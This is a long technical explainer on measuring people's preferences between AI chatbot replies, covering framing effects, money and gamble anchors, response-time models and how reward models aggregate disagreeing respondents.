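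In their example, option A wins 70% of the time when no option has a badge, 45% when either B or C has one, and 10% when both do. No mixture of people who are drawn to badges could produce these results, even though they look like the effect of badges. B's badge alone draws 25% of people away from A, and so does C's. Anyone who leaves A when both have badges would also leave if only their favourite of the two had one. So at most 50% of people can leave when both have badges, and A should keep at least 20%, not 10%.

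With real data, the developer would have to allow for chance. If 200 people saw each of the four versions, a shortfall of 10 points wouldn't be statistically significant.

The test adds little when there are only two replies in two orders. If coming first acts like a badge, the model implies frame monotonicity, and the only requirement on the overall shares is that a reply is chosen at least as often when shown first as when shown second. The shares of 62% and 48% meet this requirement, but so would the shares from many populations that contain frame-defiers. Even when data pass the test, more than one mixture of people can usually explain them.

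### A large framing effect can cost little

None of these methods measures how much people lose when a frame changes their choice. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, show that the average loss depends on how often people choose the worse option multiplied by how much worse it is for them. They argue that behavioural economists have concentrated on how often choices change and done much less to measure the harm.

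Their example is a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people chose between responses to a disease outbreak. Choices changed greatly depending on how the researchers described the outcomes, even though every option had the same expected result of 200 people surviving and 400 dying. Someone who cared only about the expected number of survivors would lose nothing by switching between options.

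Suppose a chatbot shows users both replies in random order and lets them keep one. The 14% who follow the order will keep the reply they like less about half the time, so about 7% of all choices are mistakes. The average loss across all choices is 0.007 units of utility if those users prefer one reply by 0.1 units, and 0.21 units if they prefer it by 3, even though the order effect is the same size in both cases.

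People may follow the order because they hardly care which reply they get, in which case the developer needn't worry much about the 14%. But they may also care a great deal and follow the order because they are tired or distracted.

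## Bounding the size of a value with anchored comparisons

A developer can learn how much people value an output by having them compare it with an anchor, something of known value. Suppose someone can have either an AI-written plan for their presentation or $5 in cash. If they take the plan, it is worth at least $5 to them, and if they take the cash, the plan is worth at most $5.

An anchor gives the utility scale a meaningful zero, since a plan that someone would refuse even for free is worth less than nothing to them. It also gives the scale a unit that doesn't depend on noise. Tired people choose more erratically at every price, but the price at which they take the plan half the time needn't change.

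To measure how strongly someone prefers one reply to another, a developer can add money to one side. Someone who picks the warm reply over the blunt reply plus $5 values the warm reply at least $5 more than the blunt one. But people who have already read a reply have little reason to give up money for it. The developer can instead show only a sample, such as the first page of a plan, or offer a month's access to the chatbot that wrote the reply.

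### Choosing an anchor

| Anchor | Example of a choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The plan, or $5 | $5 matters less to richer people |
| Time | The plan after a 10-minute wait, or no plan and no wait | Waiting costs busy people more |
| Probability | The plan for certain, or a 70% chance of something better | Some people dislike gambling |
| Reference output | The plan, or another plan with a known score | The result means only as much as the reference scores do |

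The third row is a standard gamble. The respondent can have the plan for certain, or take a gamble that gives them an hour with a speaking coach with probability p and no help otherwise. If the coach has a utility of 1 and no help has a utility of 0, the gamble's expected utility is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Someone who prefers the plan to a 60% chance of the coach, but prefers an 80% chance of the coach to the plan, gives the plan a utility between 0.6 and 0.8. This assumes that people judge gambles by their expected utility. Someone who dislikes gambling for its own sake will still choose the plan when the odds of getting the coach are higher, which makes the plan look more valuable than it is.

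Asking people to name a value would give more information than a yes-or-no question, but people find it hard. Bateman et al. (1995) concluded that the uncertainty these open-ended questions cause was a major concern. The two formats also tend to give different values. According to Poe (2001), Huang and Smith argued in 1998 that this gap could come from incorrectly modelling the errors in yes-or-no answers.

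### A lower bound on the average value

Suppose 300 people each choose between the plan and a sum of money, and the software randomly offers a third of them $1, a third $5 and a third $20. The plan wins 80% of the time against $1, 50% against $5 and 20% against $20. Giving everyone the lowest value that fits these shares produces a lower bound on the average:

| Value of the plan | Share of people | Lowest possible value | Contribution to the average |
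|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 | 20% | $0 | $0 |
| $1 to $5 | 30% | $1 | $0.30 |
| $5 to $20 | 30% | $5 | $1.50 |
| Over $20 | 20% | $20 | $4.00 |
| Total | 100% | | $5.80 |

Economists call this the Turnbull estimator. It makes no assumption about how values are distributed within each range, but it assumes that nobody values the plan at less than zero. With 100 people at each price, the margin of error is about $1.24, and 90% of the variance comes from the answers at $20.

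An upper bound needs an assumed maximum, because the choices don't show how far above $20 the top 20% of people value the plan. Giving everyone the highest value in their range produces an average of $7.70 plus a fifth of the maximum. The upper bound is therefore $17.70 if the assumed maximum is $50, and $207.70 if it is $1,000.

Economists have long used this method in contingent valuation, which asks people whether they would pay a stated amount for something that often has no market price, such as cleaner lakes. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 120 sets of these answers in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*. In 22% of comparisons between prices, more people said yes to the higher price, which may just be sampling error. The Turnbull method merges such prices until acceptance no longer rises with price.

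Fitting a curve to the answers gives a single average instead of a range, but that average depends on the curve chosen. Kerr, in *Dichotomous choice contingent valuation probability distributions*, found that different distributions gave nearly the same median but widely different averages. The developer can use the median to predict whether most people would choose the plan over $5, but needs the average to decide whether the plan's total value justifies its cost.

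### Correcting the bound for errors

Suppose 10% of answers flip at random. The correction for the error rate used earlier, (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e), changes the acceptance rates from 80%, 50% and 20% to 87.5%, 50% and 12.5%. The lower bound falls to

0.375 × $1 + 0.375 × $5 + 0.125 × $20 = $4.75.

Random flips inflate the upper tail because more people can flip into it than out of it. At $20, 87.5% of people prefer the cash, and a tenth of them choose the plan by mistake, which adds 8.75 percentage points to acceptance. The other 12.5% prefer the plan, and their mistakes remove 1.25 points, so acceptance rises by 7.5 points overall. At $1, errors lower acceptance by the same 7.5 points, but this hardly offsets the error at $20, because each percentage point adds 15 cents to the bound at $20 and only 1 cent at $1.

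Without a correction, the lower bound can therefore be too high. If the plan were worthless to everyone and 10% of answers flipped, the method would still give a lower bound of $2. With a top price of $10,000, the bound would be $1,000.

| Assumption | Corrected acceptance at $1, $5 and $20 | Lower bound | Upper bound if the maximum is $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 80%, 50%, 20% | $5.80 | $27.70 |
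| 10% of answers flip | 87.5%, 50%, 12.5% | $4.75 | $22.00 |
| 20% of answers flip | 100%, 50%, 0% | $3.00 | $12.50 |
| 10% of people always choose the plan | 78%, 44%, 11% | $4.22 | $19.67 |

The last row describes the other 90% of people, since those who always choose the plan reveal nothing about how much they value it. The rate of random flips can't exceed 20% in this example, because a higher rate would produce more than 20% acceptance at $20 even if nobody wanted the plan at that price.

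An error rate of 10% is plausible. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* cites evidence that people repeat 75–85% of their choices between gambles, which corresponds to error rates of 8–15%. But the correction assumes that people are equally likely to err at every price. If they mostly err when the price is close to what the plan is worth to them, few errors will occur in the upper tail, and the corrected bound may be too low.

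### When the highest price decides the result

In *Fat Tails and Truncated Bids in Contingent Valuation*, Parsons and Myers (2016) tested how much the top price matters. They asked 1,382 people in New Jersey and Delaware to vote on a one-time tax to protect the red knot, a migratory bird. Each person saw one of 12 amounts, from $25 to $10,000. Even at $10,000, 23% voted yes.

| Highest amount included | Lower bound on the average value |
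|---|---|
| $200 | $102 |
| $2,000 | $533 |
| $10,000 | $2,254 |

The median was $89 whichever amount they stopped at. The averages at the high end are hard to believe, since only 12% of respondents had heard of the bird before the survey and the average household gives about $4 to wildlife conservation. Donations understate how much people value conservation, because everyone benefits from other people's gifts, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

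Stopping at a lower amount would have hidden the problem. Parsons and Myers reviewed 86 studies and found that in about 60% of them, at least a fifth of people still said yes to the highest amount in at least one scenario. A developer should therefore include a price that almost nobody could sensibly refuse. If many people still choose the output at that price, the answers at lower prices are suspect too, because the software assigned prices at random.

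### Narrowing one person's range

One yes-or-no answer per person reveals little, so developers may want to ask follow-up questions. Suppose a respondent values the plan at $10.50, and the developer knows only that the value is between $0 and $32. With bisection, the developer offers the midpoint of the remaining range each time. The respondent chooses $16 over the plan, then the plan over $8, $12 over the plan, the plan over $10, and finally $11 over the plan. These five answers narrow the range to between $10 and $11.

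One mistake can ruin the estimate. If the respondent accidentally chooses the plan over $16, the method permanently rules out lower values. The respondent then correctly takes the cash at $24, $20, $18 and $17, which leaves an estimate of $16 to $17. With an error rate of 10% on each question, only 59% of people would answer all five correctly.

Probabilistic bisection keeps every value possible. It starts with a probability for each value, and after each answer multiplies the probabilities of the values that fit by 0.9 and the others by 0.1. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%, and next offers the price that has half the probability on each side. Here is the same respondent, starting with all values between $0 and $32 equally likely:

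| Cash offered | Choice | Probability that the plan is worth less than $16 |
|---|---|---|
| $16.00 | Plan (mistake) | 10% |
| $23.11 | Cash | 18% |
| $19.16 | Cash | 32% |
| $16.97 | Cash | 58% |
| $13.72 | Cash | 92% |
| $7.62 | Plan | 85% |

After six questions, there is a 72% probability that the value lies between $7.62 and $13.72. The range is wider than the one from ordinary bisection, but it includes the true value. The update depends on an accurate error rate, and assuming a rate that is too low gives mistaken answers too much weight. The developer can replace the fixed rate with a logistic curve, which allows for more errors when the cash and the plan are close in value.

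Both methods assume that all of a person's answers reflect the same value. Cameron and Quiggin (1994), in *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire*, found that the values underlying people's first and second answers were highly correlated but not identical, and that treating them as identical could severely distort the estimates.

### What more answers can guarantee

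A developer who doesn't know the error rate can choose the value that contradicts the fewest answers. Suppose a respondent takes the plan over $1, $2, $4 and $5, but takes the cash at $3, $6, $7 and $8. A value between $5 and $6 contradicts only the answer at $3, while a value in any other range contradicts at least two answers.

In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert prove that a general version of this approach works. As the number of randomly chosen questions grows, the preference that contradicts the fewest answers becomes almost certain to be close to the person's true preference. The researcher needn't know the link function or how often people err. The main requirements are:

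- The person has a stable preference and, whenever they aren't indifferent, is more likely to choose the option they prefer than the other one.
- The questions eventually cover the whole range of options.
- The researcher rules out some kinds of preference in advance, including those with broad regions of indifference.

The last requirement is necessary because many preferences can fit a finite set of answers. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), an earlier version of the work, shows that without such limits, a researcher could fit every answer perfectly and still move towards concluding that the person is indifferent between everything. Assuming that people always prefer more money helps to prevent this. Chatbot replies have no such natural order, but a developer can create one by pairing each reply with a sum of money.

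The guarantee applies as the number of questions grows without limit, so it doesn't promise a good estimate from 20 questions. For sufficiently simple families of preferences, the paper also bounds the number of questions needed. If the error rate e is the same on every question, the bound is proportional to 1 / (1 − 2e)², so it is 25 times as large at an error rate of 40% as with no errors. The guarantee also doesn't cover someone who always chooses the plan, because that person is more likely to be wrong than right whenever the cash is worth more to them.

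The theorem recovers the order of a person's preferences but not how strong they are. The order is enough to put a money value on a reply, because it shows which sum the person would accept in its place, but it doesn't show how much more $20 is worth to them than $10. *Preference Identification* finds that utilities are harder to recover than preferences, because some utility functions that fit the answers approach the true one while others may not. *Recovering utility* (2023) studies how to estimate utility from noisy choices.

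Gambles can reveal these gaps. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility* estimates a person's utility for every sum between $0 and $100,000 from choices between gambles, such as a 45% chance of $3,800 or a 35% chance of $32,800. It sets the utility of $0 at 0 and of $100,000 at 1, then finds the curve and noise level that make the person's choices most probable. The curve must rise with money and can't get steeper, so the method assumes that the person doesn't seek risk.

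The paper tested the method on a simulated person. Estimates improved with more questions when the method also estimated the noise, but hardly improved when the researchers fixed the noise at a wrong level. Assumptions about the curve's shape reduced the number of questions needed, and so did choosing gambles varied enough to give information about every sum.

The simulated person was far less consistent than real people usually are. At the chosen noise level, they would pick a guaranteed $100,000 over nothing only 52.5% of the time. In a test that estimated utility at 200 sums of money, the largest error still averaged 0.15 after 1,000 questions, even though the true values ranged only from 0 to 0.1. The simulations therefore support the theory but don't show how many questions a human respondent would need.

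### The anchor as a frame

An anchor can influence the value it is supposed to measure. People may take the first price as a hint about what the output is worth, or start from it and adjust too little. Whitehead and colleagues warn that follow-up questions are prone to this starting-point bias.

A developer can test for it by randomizing the first price and telling respondents that the software chose it at random. Suppose half the respondents start at a low price and half at a high one, and everyone then chooses between the plan and $1, $5 and $20:

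| First price | Choose the plan over $1 | Over $5 | Over $20 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75% | 42% | 14% | $4.53 |
| High | 85% | 58% | 26% | $7.07 |

Frame monotonicity means that a high starting price never makes anyone less willing to choose the plan. If it holds, people who choose the plan after a low starting price prefer it to the cash, so the plan's average value is at least $4.53 before any correction for noise. The $7.07 figure relies on choices that depend on the starting price.

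Respondents may also answer with a different price in mind from the one they see. In the red knot survey, 17% of people expected to pay less than the stated tax and 21% expected to pay more. When the stated tax was $10,000, about a third expected to pay less. When Parsons and Myers used the amounts people actually expected to pay, the lower bound fell from $2,254 to $1,508.

Another warning sign is insensitivity to quantity. People who value a month of access to a chatbot should usually value a year more. If separate groups choose the month and the year over $20 equally often, their answers may express approval of the chatbot rather than a willingness to give up $20. People voting on the red knot tax may similarly have been expressing support for the environment in general.

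Whitehead and colleagues tested 52 differences that economic theory predicts, including higher values for larger benefits and for hypothetical payments than for real ones. At the 10% significance level, they found 60% of these differences using Turnbull estimates and 37% using a common curve-based estimate. They caution against judging contingent valuation by these results, since better statistical models might detect more of the differences. They also cite a 2020 study in which values responded to quantity when people answered a series of separate yes-or-no questions, but not when they answered single questions.

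Hypothetical payment is probably the easiest of these problems to reduce. Parsons and Myers asked people how certain they were that they would vote the same way in a real ballot, and gave less weight to uncertain answers. This lowered acceptance at $10,000 from 23% to 15% and the lower bound to $1,030, which is still implausibly high. Developers studying AI outputs can often make the choice real by telling respondents that the software will pick one of their choices at random and carry it out. Someone who chose the plan over $20 may then get the plan instead of the $20. This gives people a reason to treat every choice as real, and the developer never pays anyone more than the highest price.

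## Using response times to measure strength of preference

Measuring strength of preference with anchors requires asking people extra questions. Software can also record how long each choice takes, with almost no extra effort. People tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option, so the time may show how strong a preference is.

### What a 60% share can't show

Suppose a respondent compares the warm and blunt replies many times, and the utility difference fluctuates. In 60% of comparisons, the warm reply is ahead by 1 unit. In the other 40%, the blunt reply is ahead by 2. The warm reply wins 60% of the time, but the average difference is

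0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2,

which favours the blunt reply. The noise averages zero but is skewed, because it often helps the warm reply a little and sometimes helps the blunt one a lot. The same numbers could describe 60 people who slightly prefer warmth and 40 who strongly prefer bluntness.

As Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) explain in *Time Will Tell*, choices alone can't reveal which option has the higher average utility unless we assume something about the noise. If a person prefers A by one unit in 99 choices and B by more than 99 units in the hundredth, B has the higher average utility even though A was chosen 99% of the time. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models assume that the noise is symmetric, which implies that the option chosen more often has the higher average utility.

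The 2018 version of *Time Will Tell* shows how skewed noise can arise naturally. A person whose willingness to take risks varies over time chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a 5% chance of 20. They take the certain payment 60% of the time, but the gamble has a slightly higher average utility because they value it so highly when they are most willing to take risks.

### What slow choices reveal

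Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that people choose faster when the utility difference at that moment is larger, whichever option it favours. Psychologists have found this pattern when people judge which of two numbers is larger and when they choose between colours. The explanation is that options close in value take longer to tell apart.

Let p be the share choosing the warm reply, and let F(warm, t) and F(blunt, t) be the shares of each reply's choosers who have answered by time t. The warm reply has at least as high an average utility if

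F(blunt, t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F(warm, t) at every time t.

In other words, at every moment, at least as many people must have chosen the warm reply as the blunt one. Here are two invented groups of 100 people:

| Time | Group 1: warm | Group 1: blunt | Group 2: warm | Group 2: blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 5 seconds | 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| By 10 seconds | 30 | 15 | 22 | 31 |
| By 20 seconds | 52 | 32 | 50 | 39 |
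| In total | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

If warm stays ahead throughout in group 1, we can pair each blunt choice with a different warm choice that was at least as fast. Each difference in favour of bluntness is then offset by one at least as large in favour of warmth, so the average can't favour bluntness. This argument holds whatever the distribution of the noise.

In group 2, many blunt choices came early, so some people may strongly prefer bluntness. The condition fails, but that doesn't prove that the blunt reply has the higher average. The condition can confirm the majority's choice or leave the question open, but it can't overturn it, because the majority's option always has more choices once all responses are counted.

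Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that response times might also help when a frame reverses people's choices. If the condition holds under only one frame, the choices made under that frame may be closer to people's true preferences. This inference is risky when the frame is the order of the replies, because someone who picks the first reply without reading the second will answer quickly even if they would have disliked it on reflection.

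### Ranking replies that nobody compared

If the noise is symmetric, the majority's choice shows which of two options has the higher average utility, even without response times. Response times can then help rank two options that nobody compared with each other, as long as people compared each with the same third option.

Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer the warm reply to a third reply, C, and 80 of another 100 prefer the blunt reply to C. Under Bradley–Terry, the blunt reply must be better than the warm one. But if people's impressions of the warm reply vary more, it could have a larger average lead over C despite winning less often.

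The relevant time is when half of all respondents have chosen the winning reply. Larger utility differences produce faster choices, and with symmetric noise the difference is above its average for half of the respondents. With 100 respondents, the 50th to choose the winner therefore has a difference close to the average. If the 50th choice of the warm reply over C takes 8 seconds and the 50th choice of the blunt reply over C takes 12, the warm reply has the larger average lead over C and ranks above the blunt one.

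If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, the method can predict how often one reply would beat the other. Suppose instead that 80 of 100 people choose warm over C, 70 of 100 choose blunt over C, and the 50th vote for blunt takes 12 seconds. If 63 people choose warm over C within 12 seconds, the method predicts that 63% would choose warm over blunt.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested the method on real choices between snacks, using data from Clithero's *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times* (2018). The method correctly predicted 80.7% of the choices they hadn't used to estimate preferences. Its predictions of how often people would choose each snack were off by 23.7 percentage points on average, compared with 20.9 for Clithero's more specific model.

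In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani applied the method to two sets of real choices between lotteries. The first had 60 people making 960 choices each, and the second had 30 people making 200 each. The method correctly predicted 76% of new choices in the first set and 72% in the second, while standard models that used only choices reached at most 60% and 59%. The standard models also assumed a formula for people's attitudes to risk, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the response times. The method had no consistent advantage in predicting choice shares.

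The participants judged each pair of lotteries 20 to 48 times. People who compare chatbot replies usually see each pair once, so a developer would have to pool response times from different people and assume that a given response time indicates the same strength of preference in all of them.

### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model describes how a choice might unfold. Evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, but on average it moves towards the better option at a rate equal to the utility difference, v = uA − uB. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches an upper boundary, a, and B when it reaches −a. After t seconds, the evidence is

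E(t) = vt + B(t),

where B(t) is random noise with variance t. This gives

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)),

mean time = (a / v) × tanh(av), or a² if v = 0,

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with utilities multiplied by 2a. If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(av). Dividing it by the mean time therefore leaves v / a, which is the strength of preference relative to the boundary. With a = 3:

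| Utility difference v | Share choosing A | Average choice | Mean time | Average choice ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64.6% | 0.29 | 8.7 seconds | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 0.91 | 5.4 seconds | 0.17 |
| 1 | 99.8% | 1.00 | 3.0 seconds | 0.33 |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.5 seconds | 0.67 |

In 100 comparisons, A would probably win every time in both of the last two rows. The choices alone would then give no finite estimate of either preference's strength, but the times show that one preference is twice as strong as the other. Times add much less when preferences are weak. As v rises from 0 to 0.1, the mean time falls only from 9 to 8.7 seconds, while A's share of choices rises from 50% to nearly 65%.

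The boundary represents caution, and it can differ between people. Someone with v = 0.5 but a boundary of 1.5 would choose A 82% of the time and take 1.9 seconds on average. Their ratio is 0.33, twice that of the more cautious person in the table with the same preference. A time limit could have the same effect by making people less cautious.

If a person sometimes chooses each option, the developer can correct for caution. The log-odds of choosing A equal 2av and the ratio equals v / a, so multiplying them and halving the result gives v². This doesn't work if the person always chooses the same option, because the log-odds are then infinite.

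### Using times to train models

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* learns what people value from their choices among many options. It describes each option by a list of features, divides the average choice for each pair by the mean response time, and then uses linear regression on these ratios to find how much each feature contributes to utility.

Reward models need a different approach because most pairs have only one answer, and a single response time is a poor estimate of the mean. A developer could train a model to predict the mean time, but errors in its predictions would distort the utilities. For example, if the predicted time is 10% too long, the estimated utility difference will be 9% too small.

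Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, reduce this problem by starting with a rough estimate of utility, r₀, which can come from choices alone. They then find the utility difference r that minimizes the average of

(choice − (time − predicted time) × r₀ − r × predicted time)².

If the rough estimate is 10% too high and the predicted time is 10% too long, the final estimate is off by only about 1%, because the two errors multiply.

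Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, avoid predicting the time at all. They minimize the average of

time × g² / 2 − choice × g,

where g is the estimated ratio. If many people answer the same pair, the best g is the average choice divided by the mean time. For pairs with one answer each, a model of how utility depends on the options' features lets the answers inform one another.

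Dividing the averages can fail when people disagree. Take the earlier example in which 70% of people prefer the warm reply by one logistic unit and 30% prefer the blunt reply by four. With a boundary of 3, the first group takes 8.3 seconds on average and the second takes 4.3. Warm wins 52% of the choices, so the ratio favours warm even though the average utility favours blunt. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving each choice a weight that depends on its response time, with very fast choices counting most. The weighted average gives the correct average preference, even if each person answers only once and anonymously. But the method assumes everyone has the same boundary.

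Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) make a weaker assumption in *ResponseRank*. They use only the order of the times, and only within groups of similar comparisons:

1. Group the comparisons, for example by respondent.
2. Rank each group's comparisons from fastest to slowest.
3. Train the reward model to give chosen replies higher scores, with larger gaps for faster choices.

For two comparisons in a group, let s₁ be the utility lead of the chosen reply in the faster comparison and s₂ the lead in the slower one. Training maximizes

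e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1).

This equals 0.49 if s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, but 0.22 if the values are swapped. The model therefore learns that the faster choice probably reflects the stronger preference. For a group with only one comparison, the expression reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

The main tests of these methods differ in whether they used real people's times:

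| Study | Response times | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* | Simulated, using models fitted to people in three datasets | Find a person's favourite option in limited time | Fewer mistakes than with choices alone |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Synthetic and semi-synthetic data | Estimate utilities, including for images | Better than choices alone |
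| Echenique, Fallah and Jordan | From people | Choose between money sooner and money later | 6% error on new choices, better than choices alone |
| Echenique and colleagues | Simulated, and from people choosing between money sooner and later | Estimate a group's average preference | Better than choices alone |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, first test | Simulated | Compare artificial items with known utilities | Matched Bradley–Terry with 61–83% of the data |
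| Kaufmann and colleagues, second test | From people | Compare AI replies | Response times did not help |

Only the last test used response times from people comparing AI-written text. Its dataset, MultiPref, records how long each respondent spent on each comparison. Even after grouping the comparisons by respondent and text length, Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that response time was not a useful measure of preference strength in this dataset. One likely reason is that the recorded times also included the time respondents spent stating how strong their preference was, judging the replies on several qualities and justifying their answers.

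Agreement between respondents worked better. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by how far four respondents agreed, the reward model scored 3 percentage points higher than a Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench 2, a separate test. Some of the gain may have come from the extra answers, since the ranking used all four people's answers and the Bradley–Terry model learned from only one per comparison. Using stated strength ("slight" or "clear") raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

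### Reading, skimming and interruptions

Reading time can hide the differences in decision time these methods rely on. Suppose two pairs of replies have utility differences of 1 and 2, so people take 3.0 and 1.5 seconds to decide. If each pair also takes 20 seconds to read, the total times are 23.0 and 21.5 seconds. The ratios (1 divided by total time) become 0.043 and 0.047, so a preference that is twice as strong looks only 7% stronger. If the second pair takes 25 seconds to read, its ratio falls to 0.038 and the stronger preference looks weaker.

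The usual remedy is to subtract the time people spend on anything other than deciding. In simulations from *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, leaving this time in made little difference, but the model assumed that it was constant for each person. Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks it may depend on the text. Their method is designed to tolerate small errors in this time, but ignoring the difference between a one-line reply and a long essay produces a large error.

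Subtracting reading time also assumes that people read first and decide afterwards. Someone comparing the replies to the nervous presenter may decide halfway through the blunt one. If the buttons were hidden until they finished reading, their response time would then mostly measure how quickly they click. Boag et al. (2025) stress in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling* that reliable conclusions depend on the task closely matching the model's assumptions, and comparisons of long replies may not.

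Differences in speed between people also matter. In Kaufmann and colleagues' drift-diffusion simulations, some groups of comparisons were systematically slower than others. Ranking response times within each group predicted 77.7% of choices, compared with 76.3% for a Bradley–Terry model without response times. Ranking all the times together predicted only 69.9%, so using response times without accounting for differences in speed may be worse than not using them at all.

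Interruptions can distort the average response time. If a respondent takes a 10-minute break during one of 100 comparisons that normally take 3 seconds each, the mean time triples to 9 seconds and the estimated strength of preference falls by two thirds. Methods that use ranks or the time of the 50th vote are much less sensitive to one long pause.

Skimming causes the opposite problem, because careless answers are fast and can look like strong preferences. But a quick answer might be sensible if the first line shows that a reply is useless. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* suggests using eye tracking to identify people who aren't paying attention, but this would be hard with a large online panel.

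| What affects the clock | Possible correction |
|---|---|
| Reading long replies | Compare times only between pairs of similar length |
| Reading speed and caution | Compare times only within the same person |
| Extra questions | Record when the person first chooses a reply, before asking anything else |
| Interruptions | Pause the clock when the person leaves the page, and use ranks instead of averages |
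| Skimming | Use catch trials to find careless respondents |

Before using response times to train a model, a developer can check them by showing people the same comparisons twice. Among comparisons with texts of similar length, each person should repeat their fast choices more often than their slow ones. If people repeat both equally often, the times probably aren't measuring strength of preference, and the developer should leave them out.

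## Combining people who disagree

Suppose 60% of respondents prefer the warm reply to the blunt one by 3 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer the blunt one by 10. Under the logistic curve, the first group chooses the warm reply 95% of the time and the second group almost never does. The warm reply therefore wins 57% of the pooled choices, and a Bradley–Terry model puts it ahead by 0.29. But the average difference is

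0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2,

which favours the blunt reply.

The pooled model goes wrong because the logistic curve flattens out, so someone who prefers the blunt reply by 10 votes almost exactly like someone who prefers it by 4. If the second group preferred the blunt reply by 4 instead of 10, the average preference would favour the warm reply by 0.2, but the warm reply's share would rise only from 57.2% to 57.9%.

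### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The figure of −2.2 assumes that a unit of utility counts the same for everyone. We can't verify this from people's choices, because each person's unit depends on how noisy their choices are. If both groups cared equally but the second group's choices had 0.3 times as much noise, the differences on a common scale would be 3 and −3, and the average would be 0.6 in favour of the warm reply.

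Any common unit involves a judgement about what should count equally. Using money treats a dollar as equally valuable to rich and poor people. Scoring everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1 gives someone who hardly cares about any of the options the same weight as someone who cares a lot.

People who reject all comparisons of utility between people can still say that 60% prefer the warm reply, or that one reply is better than another if everyone prefers it. But they can't say that a minority's strong objection outweighs a majority's mild preference, and they consider average utility meaningless.

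Those who accept the comparisons still have to decide what to maximize. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes one reply worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both replies have an average utility of 2, but a rule that maximizes the product of people's utilities favours the first, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

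### A reward model as a voting rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a standard reward model trained on comparisons from people with differing preferences ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparison data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each reply any score.

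Suppose the developer adds a third reply, a clumsy version of the blunt one. The 60% who like warmth rank the replies warm, blunt, clumsy. The other 40% rank them blunt, clumsy, warm. If nobody makes mistakes, the results are:

| Reply | Against warm | Against blunt | Against clumsy | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Blunt | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

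The reward model ranks the blunt reply first and predicts that it would beat the warm one 58% of the time, although 60% of people prefer the warm one. Without the clumsy reply, the warm reply would have come first. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies like the clumsy reply are common, because language models produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to replies with close copies, but somebody has to decide what counts as close.

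Some developers replace the votes on each pair of replies with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues note that the model then ranks replies by how many pairs they win, which puts the warm reply first. This routine step can therefore reverse the ranking.

The votes aren't enough to determine which ranking is better on average. If everyone's favourite reply is worth 1 and their least favourite 0, the warm reply averages 0.6. The blunt reply averages 0.4 + 0.6v, where v is its value to people who prefer warmth. The blunt reply is therefore better only when v is more than a third, but the reward model ranks it first whatever v is.

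People who prefer warmth could also get their way by lying. If they claimed to prefer the clumsy reply to the blunt one, the Borda counts would be 60% for warm, 50% for clumsy and 40% for blunt. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a training method, the Median-of-MLEs, that aims to remove most of the incentive to lie.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks replies by average utility if people's differences from the average are independent across replies and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every reply. This fails when a reply matters a great deal to a few people. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off students, who prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which helps most users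 slightly and harms poorer ones a lot.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons made by people who disagree. However, they warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a ratio called distortion. It is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility a training method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average.

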